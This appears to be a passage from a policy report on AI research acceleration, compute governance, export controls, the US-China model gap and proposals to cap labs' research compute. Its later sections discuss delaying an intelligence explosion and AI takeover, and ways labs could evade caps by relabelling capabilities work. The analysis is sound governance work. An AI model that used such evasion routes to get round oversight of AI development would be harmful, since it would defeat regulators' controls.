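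Two other considerations favour Tadepalli. First, if labour and research compute are complements, a lab loses more when researchers sit idle, so it will pay more to keep them supplied with compute. Tadepalli finds that AI's share of the joint effect would then stay below 75% even if the cost quadrupled with each doubling. One researcher told METR they were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute", which suggests that labour and compute are complements. Second, the weight on labour may be too high. Labs spend less on staff than on R&D compute, and if they spend on each input in proportion to what it contributes, labour's exponent should be below 0.55. With an exponent of one-third and constant costs, AI's share of the whole acceleration would be only 27%.

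### Whether Anthropic added the compute

Anthropic may also have been slow to move chips to research. Barlark reports that AI could have an 80% share if, after a year, the company had made less than a third of the best adjustment. Tadepalli would be "shocked" if labs did not think about compute allocation every month, and it's hard to believe that a company would neglect the question when it spends most of its money on compute. But this shows only that Anthropic had reason to review its allocation often, not that it did.

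Anthropic's spending gives a rough idea of how its research compute changed. Research compute was already growing quickly before October 2025, and that growth contributed to the earlier rate of progress, so it can explain an acceleration only if it rose above its earlier trend. For Tadepalli's split to hold with constant costs, research compute would have to be about 2.5 times higher than that trend.

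The published figures do not show such a jump. Anthropic's total compute spending has grown about fourfold a year since 2023. Epoch AI estimates that it spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025, or about $2 billion per half-year. In the first half of 2026, it spent $8.9 billion on all compute, less than a third of it on serving customers. That leaves about $6 billion or slightly more for R&D, roughly three times the average half-year of 2025. At fourfold growth a year, R&D spending would have risen 2.8-fold over the nine months between the midpoints of the two periods, so it stayed close to the earlier trend. At 2.5 times that trend, it would have exceeded $14 billion, far more than the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent on all compute.

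The third-quarter figures lead to the same result. On the old path, Anthropic would have spent about $5 billion on R&D compute, and 2.5 times that would be about $12 billion. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute for all purposes.

This is evidence against a proportional increase in research compute, but not conclusive evidence. R&D spending includes training runs, so Anthropic could have moved chips from training to experiments without changing the total. Spending is also not the same as computing power, although each dollar would have bought less in 2026 because rents were higher. The 2025 figure comes from press reports, and the calculation assumes R&D compute had been growing at the same rate as total compute.

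Better data could settle this. Anthropic published a snapshot of its compute allocation in September, but a single snapshot cannot show whether research compute grew faster after October 2025. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment midway. The check might not have separated experiments from training runs anyway.

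### How much faster researchers work

If research compute stayed near its old trend, AI must have made Anthropic's researchers at least five times as productive to double overall progress. If research compute grew as Tadepalli suggests, making them 2.5 times as productive would be enough. Measuring researchers' productivity directly is therefore another way to test the two accounts.

Kwa (2026) estimated the research speedup from the amount of code that Anthropic's staff produce. In the second quarter of 2026, each contributor merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Writing code is only part of research, so Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time on it and that AI did not help with anything else. In a Cobb-Douglas function, their total output then rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.83.

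The result barely changes if coding is easier or harder to substitute for other work than that function assumes. The elasticity in the table below is between coding and a researcher's other work, not between labour and compute.

| Elasticity between coding and other work | Coding speed needed for 8 times the code | Share of time then spent coding | Rise in total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114-fold | 3.5% | 2.56-fold |
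| 0.5 | 23-fold | 17% | 2.75-fold |
| 1 | 8-fold | 50% | 2.83-fold |
| 2 | 4.8-fold | 83% | 2.91-fold |
| 3 | 4.2-fold | 95% | 3.07-fold |

If coding and other work are complements, researchers who code faster spend the time they save on other work, which raises their total output. They produce 8 times as much code only if AI makes coding enormously faster. If the two are substitutes, researchers spend most of their time coding, and a smaller gain in speed produces the same amount of code. The estimates are so close partly by luck, because the effect of the elasticity nearly cancels when code output rises about 7.4-fold, and the actual increase was 8-fold.

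The bigger problem is that the new code may be less valuable than the old. AI tends to use more lines for the same function. In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Kwa calculates that a middle figure of 1.83 would cut the real increase in code to 4.4-fold. If AI also helps more with unimportant code than with important code, total output would rise only 1.8- to 2.1-fold. Researchers may also write programs they wouldn't have bothered with before, or code more than is useful because they enjoy it. On the other hand, a 1.3-fold speed-up of their other work would raise the original estimate from 2.83 to 3.22. Kwa settled on a central estimate of about 2.5 from coding agents alone, and noted that others at METR disagreed with the analysis.

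People's own estimates vary more. In a METR (2026) survey, technical workers reported that AI had raised the value of their work by a median of 1.4- to 2-fold, and their speed by 3-fold. Staff in Anthropic's polls, who voted with emoji, judged their own speed rather than the value of their work, which may explain some of the 12-fold figure from those polls. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

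Self-reports have also been badly wrong before. In METR's trial of early 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. AI has improved greatly since then, and METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why the new results were unreliable. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those most helped by AI probably had the strongest reason to refuse, so the estimated speed-up was likely too low. Some developers also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

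METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids the refusals by giving everyone an AI model. METR randomly assigned participants to either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, both made by Anthropic. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same program, which fine-tunes a model (trains an existing model further). Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

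The comparison between two models is useful because Anthropic's staff already had AI when the acceleration began. By Kwa's account, Anthropic probably had Opus 4.6 internally in the last quarter of 2025, when each contributor's code output was 2.5 times the old level. By the second quarter of 2026, it was 8 times the old level. Kwa's square-root formula implies that total output rose 1.8-fold between those quarters, the same as in the pilot. The match may be a coincidence, since the pilot covered only one task. That task, speeding up a program, also has a clear measure of success and provides little evidence about whether AI helps people choose better research questions.

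The table converts these estimates into a speed-up of algorithmic progress, using Greenblatt's exponents and keeping research compute on its old path.

| Evidence | Rise in researchers' output | Speed-up of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of technical workers | 1.4- to 2-fold | 1.2- to 1.5-fold |
| Randomised pilot, Fable 5 compared with Opus 4.6 | 1.8-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Code output at Anthropic, spring 2026 | 2.5-fold | 1.7-fold |
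| Slack polls at Anthropic, October 2026 | 12-fold | 3.9-fold |

For overall progress to double in speed, algorithmic progress has to be about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and only the polls imply a speedup that large. Anthropic's researchers could have become much more productive after the spring, since they use models that nobody outside the company has. But by Kwa's formula, a 5.3-fold rise in their output would require 28 times as much code as in 2021 to 2024. More research compute would close some of the gap, but the spending figures limit how much it could have grown.

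The gap also closes if Anthropic's progress has not doubled. Suppose it sped up 1.4-fold, which is METR's estimate with all developers included. If algorithms supplied half to two-thirds of earlier progress, they would have to improve 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast as before. If research compute stayed on its earlier trend, researchers' output would have to rise 2.4- to 2.9-fold to achieve this, a range that includes Kwa's central estimate. A smaller acceleration would therefore fit the evidence on code and spending better than a doubling does, although METR saw evidence for the doubling but could not publish it.

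## Whether controlling chips and training runs controls AI

If a shortage of chips slows AI research, a government that controls chips could slow research on purpose. Compute governance is the regulation of AI through chips, data centres and the size of training runs. Governments have mainly tried training thresholds, which place duties on developers that train a model with more than a set number of operations, and export controls, which keep advanced chips away from particular countries and companies.

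### The case for governing compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the case most fully. Its 19 authors came from universities, policy institutes and OpenAI. It begins with the three technical inputs to AI: data, algorithms and compute. Governments find data, algorithms and trained models hard to control because anyone who has them can copy them and pass them on. Compute differs in four ways.

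1. Compute is detectable. Large-scale AI work often takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a great deal of power.
2. Compute is excludable. Chips are physical objects, so a government can keep them from someone.
3. Compute is quantifiable. Developers can report how much they use, and regulators can check.
4. Few firms make it. A handful of companies dominate chip design, chip manufacture and the machines that print the circuits.

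None of this would help a regulator much if people could build dangerous AI on a few ordinary computers. The argument therefore also depends on dangerous capabilities taking a great deal of compute. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is important for the most advanced general models. But they acknowledge limits to their approach, including dangerous narrow models that take little compute to train, algorithmic progress, and evasion.

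If the premises hold, governments can see who is developing advanced AI, influence who gets to develop it, and enforce rules. The proposals range from making cloud companies report large training runs to building chips whose connections limit how many can work together. The authors disagree about which would be desirable. They warn that careless controls could invade privacy and concentrate power, and they recommend exempting small-scale computing from them.

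### Thresholds for training runs

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission could now evaluate general-purpose models itself and restrict their access to the market. The Commission can also fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

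American measures have mostly used a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above that size, or above 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued that month, would have restricted exports of large models' parameters, but the government never enforced it and formally withdrew it in November 2026. California's law on frontier AI, which took effect in January 2026, also uses the 10²⁶ threshold and requires the largest developers above it to publish how they manage catastrophic risks.

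In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend thresholds on training compute as one tool among many. Regulators can use a threshold to decide which models to examine more closely, though crossing it does not prove that a model is dangerous. Developers can work out whether a model will cross the threshold before training begins, whereas they usually can't run a capability test until there is a model to test.

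A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year as training runs grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028 and 81 would exceed 10²⁶. A regulator would struggle to examine that many models closely, and many would be far from the frontier by then.

### Controls on chip exports

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the newest rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), describes a gradual tightening of the restrictions "in fits and starts".

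| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | First controls on advanced AI chips for China |
| November 2023 | Companies with headquarters in China need a licence wherever they operate |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule sets up worldwide licensing, which the government never enforces |
| January 2026 | Nvidia's H200 and similar chips become eligible for case-by-case approval for China |
| May 2026 | Guidance confirms that the 2023 requirement still applies |
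| November 2026 | Rule extends to overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies |

The January 2026 change loosened the controls, though exporters still had to apply for a licence. Under the conditions in the Federal Register, shipments of a given chip to China and Macau could not exceed half the number shipped to American customers.

The May guidance concerned Chinese companies with operations abroad. The issue was whether they had been able to obtain high-end chips through countries such as Malaysia (Quartz, 2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, told exporters to keep seeking licences for such sales.

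The November rule also covers rented chips. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre they know will supply a significant amount of compute to companies from China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already do so have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt. Because of the risk that chips will be sent elsewhere, sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence unless the buyer is American.

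Morrison Foerster reports that "significant" means a total processing performance above 12 million. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. At its 8-bit speed, an H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. At 40% of their top speed, that many chips would take more than five years to do 10²⁶ FLOP and about six months to do 10²⁵.

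The limit applies to one data centre or to several that work together as a unit, so its wording would let a company rent smaller amounts of compute in many unconnected places. These scattered chips would be of little use for one huge pretraining run, but they could support experiments, serving customers, or much of reinforcement learning, in which separate groups of chips can generate attempts at tasks.

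### Tracking and withholding chips

Large data centres are easy to find, but chips can be hard to follow after a sale. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, used Nvidia chips in South-East Asian data centres to provide computing power to Chinese customers. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the company is also suspected of diverting some advanced chips into China. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) puts Megaspeed's deals with Nvidia at $12 billion. If an H100-equivalent with its share of a server costs $30,000 to $40,000, that would pay for 300,000 to 400,000 of them, a quarter to a third of what Anthropic used at the end of 2025. It is unclear how many chips reached China.

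The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. The rule on remote access came 17 months later. When asked about the department's delay in restricting sales to Megaspeed, Trump suggested that the Commerce Secretary may have wanted to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China. A government that can withhold chips may therefore decide not to. Jensen Huang, who had argued for selling more chips to China, resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before the rule, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed.

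Renting is a deeper problem for the claim that compute is excludable. Only one party can own a chip, but the owner can sell time on it remotely to someone in another country. Until November, the rules did not clearly prohibit this. Morrison Foerster notes that the government's statements about whether earlier rentals were legal are contestable. To control renting, a regulator has to know who uses each data centre and who owns those customers, which takes much more information than counting chips at a border.

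The concentration of supply is currently the strongest of the four premises, because one company in Taiwan makes almost all advanced AI chips. But the United States does not control the whole supply chain. Some senators want to compel allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on selling to Chinese chipmakers. Export controls also give China a strong reason to build its own chip industry. If it succeeds, supply will be less concentrated, and controls that worked well for a few years will become less effective.

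### Capabilities that training thresholds miss

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, published the best-known critique of compute thresholds in 2024. She argues that a model's training compute is an unreliable guide to its risk and that the link between them keeps changing, which makes fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026).

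Recent models support the first half of that argument. According to Kaplan, most Claude models of 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, so an American threshold of that size would not cover them if it were applied to each model separately. California's law partly avoids this problem because its duties apply to the company once it has trained one model above the threshold. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual formula (6 × parameters × tokens), that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the European threshold and less than a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4.

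There are several ways to get more capability than a model's training compute would suggest. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes three of them.

- Fine-tuning usually takes less than 1% of the compute used for pretraining, yet it can change what a model is able to do. The European Commission's guidelines generally treat a company that modifies someone else's model as a new provider only if the change uses more than a third of the original compute.
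- Distillation trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. The new model can come close to the old one's abilities with much less compute, because the expensive work of finding good answers has already happened.
- Extra inference compute lets a finished model reason for longer or try a problem many times. None of this counts as training.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) treats such methods as problems that better legal drafting can reduce. Drafting works best for reinforcement learning, which is still training, so a law can add its compute to the total, as California's does. Distillation is harder to cover. A regulator could count the compute that produced the stronger model's answers, but not if the developer secretly collected them from another company's service.

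Inference is even harder to control. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) notes that a model below a training-compute threshold might match models above it if given enough inference compute. A threshold that included inference would depend on how each user ran the model, so the developer could not know in advance whether the model would cross it. But according to the same paper, a model at GPT-4's level probably could not make good use of 100,000 times the normal inference compute without much more research.

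Greater use of inference makes training thresholds less effective but chip controls more useful. Long reasoning and large numbers of AI agents need chips every time they run, so a country with few chips can't do much of either, even with an excellent model. Hooker's critique therefore applies much more to the EU's threshold than to American export controls.

### How efficiency spreads capability

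Sastry and colleagues compare compute with uranium in an appendix. Both are physical and hard to produce, but the compute needed for a given AI capability may shrink by two-thirds every year, while the uranium needed for a bomb doesn't.

Suppose training a model with a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. The table shows how much it would take later at three rates of efficiency gain within the range of published estimates. The last column gives the number of H100s needed to do the training in a month at 40% of their top speed, if efficiency triples each year.

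| Years from now | Efficiency doubles each year | Efficiency triples each year | Efficiency grows sixfold each year | H100s needed for a month (tripling) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 49,000 |
| 1 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 16,000 |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 5,400 |
| 3 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ | 1,800 |
| 4 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 7.7 × 10²² | 600 |

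If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the compute needed to train a model with this capability falls below the European threshold after a little over two years. After four years, it is about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which 600 H100s could do in a month. Under the November rule, a Chinese company can rent more chips than that from one data centre. Chips also get cheaper. If a dollar buys 49% more performance each year, the two trends together would reduce the cost of a $100 million training run to about $250,000 in four years.

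The compute needed to reach a given capability could fall more slowly for small developers. Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the historical gain from new methods appeared only in large training runs, so a developer with 600 chips might not get the full benefit.

A regulator could lower the threshold as methods improve, because a fixed threshold would stop covering models with the original capability. Heim and Koessler consider effective compute, which already accounts for efficiency, a "highly promising" measure for this purpose. But a threshold of 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP would apply to far more organisations, including some with modest budgets, and continuing to lower it would eventually mean supervising so many developers that it no longer singled out a few.

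*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of greater efficiency. The access effect is that more developers can reach a given capability. The performance effect is that every developer can do more with the compute it already has. Suppose a leading lab trains with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and a small one with 5 × 10²⁴, and a new method triples efficiency for both. The small lab can now build a model that used to take 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while the leader can build one that would have taken 1.5 × 10²⁷, which nobody could build before. An older capability has spread to the small lab, but the leader still has a hundred times as much effective compute.

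Whether this is reassuring depends on the danger. A contest between states depends mostly on who is ahead, and a lead in compute can last through any amount of shared algorithmic progress. But the level of capability an AI needs to help someone make a biological weapon is fixed, so other people having better models helps only if they use them for defence. Large developers will usually reach a dangerous capability first, so Pilz, Heim and Brown want them to look for it and warn others. Compute controls can give society time to prepare for this kind of danger, but they can't keep the capability rare forever.

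### Chinese labs under the controls

Comparing Chinese and American labs is close to a natural experiment, because only the Chinese labs have worked under export controls since 2022. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 2,048 H800s. Nvidia made the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, to comply with the first controls, and the US government banned its sale to China in 2023.

DeepSeek's V3 scored 94.1 on a composite of benchmarks from the research firm SemiAnalysis, compared with 95.5 for GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses a different index, which puts V3 level with an older model, Claude 3 Opus, making the lag almost ten months. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, one of the first models after OpenAI's o1-preview to reason at length before answering.

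Moonshot, another Chinese company, came closer to the frontier in July 2026 with Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. According to Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, DeepSeek had been extremely quick to adopt a new kind of model with R1, while Moonshot improved data, algorithms and scale along familiar lines and competed with Anthropic and OpenAI using "far, far fewer resources". In Moonshot's published results on 35 benchmarks, K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to a count in scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026).

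Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 55 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The programmer Simon Willison notes that only Claude Opus 5.5 did better, with 58, and that no open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download, had ever come so close to the top. Chinese labs make the best open-weight models, so the gap between open-weight and closed models is often used to judge China's position.

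Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the gap between open-weight and closed models. For each open-weight model, Raschka finds the first public closed model that scored at least as well and counts the days between the two releases.

| Measurement | Gap |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 at release, January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 at release, July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro when its weights became public, 4 November 2026 | 64 days |
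| Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December 2026 | 93 days |

The last two rows show how much the gap depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro did not change in November, but the gap grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. Figures from release days therefore make the followers look closer than they usually are.

Other methods give somewhat longer gaps. Epoch AI found an average of four months on its capabilities index between January and May 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete. It also finds that task length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months.

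The gap is probably wider on tests that developers can't prepare for. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on LessWrong, compares 17 benchmarks and finds that open models are 4 to 6 months behind on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Raschka points out that American labs may also have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

The difference is particularly clear in cyberattack skills. In July, British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). K3 scored 32.2%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). The gap has narrowed, though. The UK's AI Security Institute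 put it at 4 to 7 months in July, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Barry finds a similar gap for GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

### What a gap of a few months means

How far a lab is behind the leader in time implies how far behind it is in compute. Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year and efficiency about threefold, so effective compute has grown about 15-fold a year. At that rate, a lab three months behind has about half the leader's effective compute, and one ten months behind has about a tenth. If a Chinese lab had a tenth of an American rival's training compute and equally good methods, it should be about ten months behind. Most of the general measurements put the gap at three or four months, so something would have to make up for a four- or fivefold difference in compute.

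Distillation may be part of the answer. A lab that trains on the answers of Claude or GPT models benefits from the chips that trained those models, and export controls don't stop this. The Decoder suggests in a headline that distillation may explain K3's weak results on cyberattacks. American companies try to block dangerous answers about hacking, so a lab that relied on distillation would have fewer of them to learn from. But K3's developers may also have spent less effort on hacking, and the test alone isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

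Foreign chips could account for some of the rest. If Chinese labs trained models on rented or diverted Nvidia chips, they had more compute than the controls were meant to allow. In that case, the small gap is evidence of weak enforcement, and little evidence about whether AI needs compute. Chinese labs have also found better methods themselves. In Moonshot's experiments, one technique in Kimi K3 matched a standard design with 20% less training compute. It would take about seven gains of that size to make up for a fivefold difference in compute.

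This record may mean that the controls have failed. Chinese labs went from about ten months behind American ones to about three while the rules grew stricter, and they gave everyone the results by publishing the weights. It may instead mean that the controls have worked as well as such leaky rules could, and that without them Chinese labs might have been level or ahead. China has many skilled researchers and plenty of electricity, yet its labs still trail American ones. The gap is wider on private tests and in cyberattacks, where copying probably helps least.

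The second reading relies on a comparison that nobody can observe, but the first has a similar weakness, because a shrinking gap does not show what the gap would have been. Amazon is an imperfect comparison. Export controls do not limit its access to chips, and its Ergo model leads American open-weight models. Raschka puts Ergo 175 days behind the closed frontier at its release on 1 December, so it was about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. Access to chips is therefore not enough to put a company near the frontier. However, Amazon may have had little reason to release its best work openly, so Ergo's lag does not show that Moonshot would gain nothing from more chips.

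The answer also depends on what the controls are for. If the aim was to keep China from having nearly the best AI, they have failed. If it was to delay China, a few months can still be valuable. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models to fix software before similar abilities become available without safeguards. If the aim was to limit how much AI China can run, benchmark scores are almost irrelevant, because they measure how good a model is, not how many copies of it a country can run.

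The November rule may provide a better test. Data centres that serve Chinese companies need a licence by 17 February 2027 to keep supplying large amounts of compute. The test will work only if the government enforces the rule strictly and does not grant licences generously. If the gap then widens over the following year, rented chips were probably important. If the gap stays the same, Chinese labs either had enough chips at home or did not need as many as supporters of controls assume.

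An intelligence explosion could make the same gap matter far more. If AI progress became eight times as fast, a three-month lead would equal two years of progress at today's pace. Followers would speed up too as they automated their own research, but they could not distil models that the leading lab used only internally. They would have to rely more on their own chips, so export controls that make little difference to the gap today might make a large difference then.

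## Proposals to limit research compute or pretraining loss

A lab could go through a software intelligence explosion without ever doing an unusually large training run. A million H100-equivalents running at 40% of their top speed perform about 2.5 × 10²⁸ operations a year. That is enough for 250 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, or for 25 million experiments of 10²¹ FLOP, and a rule against runs above 10²⁶ FLOP would allow all of them. Lowering the limit enough to cover the experiments would be impractical because a single H100 can do 10²¹ operations in about two weeks, so the rule would apply to almost everyone who trains models.

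Limits on training runs are also based on the assumption that better models need bigger runs. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws on frontier AI largely relied on this assumption just as companies were turning to other methods, such as longer reasoning. Faisal (2026) reported in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that some of the Claude models trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 advanced the frontier.

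Several proposals of late 2026 would therefore measure something else. They follow Dario Amodei's call for developers to coordinate on "pacing the frontier", or slowing the development of the most advanced AI. As Faisal describes it, Amodei's own proposal would have a lab wait a set number of days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for AI research. If training takes three months, a 90-day wait would double the time before a new model could help build its successor. The lab's staff and older models could keep working, so the rule would slow research only to the extent that the new model was better than the old one. Faisal also reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks in late November because of concerns about AI improving itself.

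The other two main proposals would limit the share of a lab's chips that goes to research, or the pretraining loss of its models.

### Disclosing how labs use their chips

In September, Anthropic published a snapshot of how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well it oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates its compute. The company said it would expect these numbers to change if developers coordinated on pacing. It also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations about the same access as its own risk assessment teams, so they can check the figures. A cap on research could affect a large part of Anthropic's compute, since serving customers accounted for less than a third of its compute spending in the first half of 2026.

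The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, published a more detailed plan on 18 November, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026). Under the plan, labs would regularly disclose how they use their chips, and an independent auditor would verify the disclosures. Each lab would log every job that runs on its chips, with the type of work, the user, the type of chip and the hours used, and convert the hours into a common unit such as H100-equivalents. People and AI classifiers would then sort the jobs by whether they make AI more capable.

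Once disclosure works, labs would move chips away from capabilities research. Larsen and Dean illustrate this with an invented lab.

| Use of chips | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and training | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguards that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

(The published figures add up to slightly less than 100%.)

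Under a cap of this kind, a lab keeps all its chips and more of them earn money, so the cap would cost it less than switching the chips off, at least while customers want more AI than it can supply. The lab would still give up much of the research that keeps it ahead of its competitors.

### What a 15% cap would achieve

The cap in the actual plan is 15%. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that imposing it from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think this is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to adopt a more durable policy.

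Simple arithmetic gives a similar delay. Cutting the share of compute used for capabilities work from 64% to 15% reduces capabilities compute 4.3-fold. If a lab's total compute grows fourfold a year, as Anthropic's spending has, its capabilities compute returns to the old level after about 12 and a half months. You's finding that OpenAI's spending grows threefold a year would make the delay 16 months. With fourfold growth, a lab that had used only 40% of its chips for capabilities work before the cut would be delayed by eight or nine months.

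This is a delay in research compute. It matches the delay in AI progress only if labs obey the cap, their total compute keeps growing at the same rate even though they expect slower progress, and researchers can't make up for lost experiments. If researchers can make up for them, the delay in progress is shorter. But slower progress also means weaker AIs to do research, which slows progress further and lengthens the delay.

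How much researchers could make up for limits on compute depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. The table uses the equal-weight production function from the earlier section on research labour and shows research effort as a multiple of today's.

| σ | Today's labour, with the cap | 100 times the labour, no cap | 100 times the labour, with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 2.0 | 0.47 |
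| 0.71 | 0.44 | 3.9 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 10 | 4.8 |
| 2.58 | 0.57 | 35 | 34 |

With today's labour, the cap would cut research effort by roughly half whether σ is 0.5 or 2.58. With a hundred times the labour, it would cut effort by about three quarters if σ is 0.5, but by only 5% if σ is 2.58. A cap on experiments alone would therefore fail in the case that worries people most, where a huge number of AI researchers can replace experiments with thought.

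Larsen and Dean's cap is broader because it also counts internal inference that supports capabilities research, so the AI researchers and the experiments have to share the same 15% of the chips. If AI does all the research and both inputs fall 4.3-fold, research effort also falls 4.3-fold, whatever σ is. Human labour is the only input the cap doesn't limit, and labs can't increase it a hundredfold.

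A cap on a lab's share of chips also leaves the lab free to use better algorithms. These let it run more AI researchers and experiments on the chips it may still use, so the feedback behind a software explosion would continue, but more slowly. With the λ of 0.6 from the earlier example, a 4.3-fold cut in research effort would slow software progress 2.4-fold. A lab that automation had made eight times as fast would still be more than three times as fast as today. Whether progress then accelerated would still depend on r, the returns to research, so the cap can delay a software explosion but can't prevent one if r is high enough.

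Tadepalli argues that events at Anthropic support such rules, because growth in research compute explains much of the company's acceleration. Anthropic's published spending does not show the jump in research compute that this explanation requires. But the case for a cap doesn't depend on whether Tadepalli is right about the past acceleration. The cap would cut algorithmic progress to 52% of its former speed under Tadepalli's formula, which gives research compute an exponent of 0.45, and to 48% under the equal weights in Cotra's calculation, which attributes most of the acceleration to AI.

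### Relabelling research

A lab under a cap would have a strong incentive to label its capabilities research as something else. Some work is also hard to classify. Research on making models follow instructions, for example, can make them both safer and more useful. Larsen and Dean would count any work that makes AI more capable as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety, but they admit that the term is hard to define precisely and that there are many edge cases.

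In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose a definition meant to hold up when companies adjust their work to escape it. They reject the simplest definition, which would count everything an AI company does, because companies should be free to spend their remaining compute on safety and because outside access to models spreads power and information. Their definition errs on the side of counting too much, since missing real capabilities research does more damage than including harmless work. It also excludes jobs that use very little compute. If auditors find the definition too hard to apply, they suggest dropping the exemptions for narrow safety work and narrow product development.

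Even modest cheating would shorten the delay significantly. If a lab disguised capabilities research on 10% of its chips as safety work, it would actually be using 25% of its chips for capabilities research instead of 15%, and the delay would fall from the 12 and a half months calculated above to about eight.

Serving customers is another possible loophole. Customers' conversations with a model can become training data for the next one, so Larsen and Dean propose reporting that part of customer use separately. A customer could also be an AI research company. Its research would run on chips the lab had correctly labelled as serving customers, and the lab might later buy the results or the company.

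### Limits on pretraining loss

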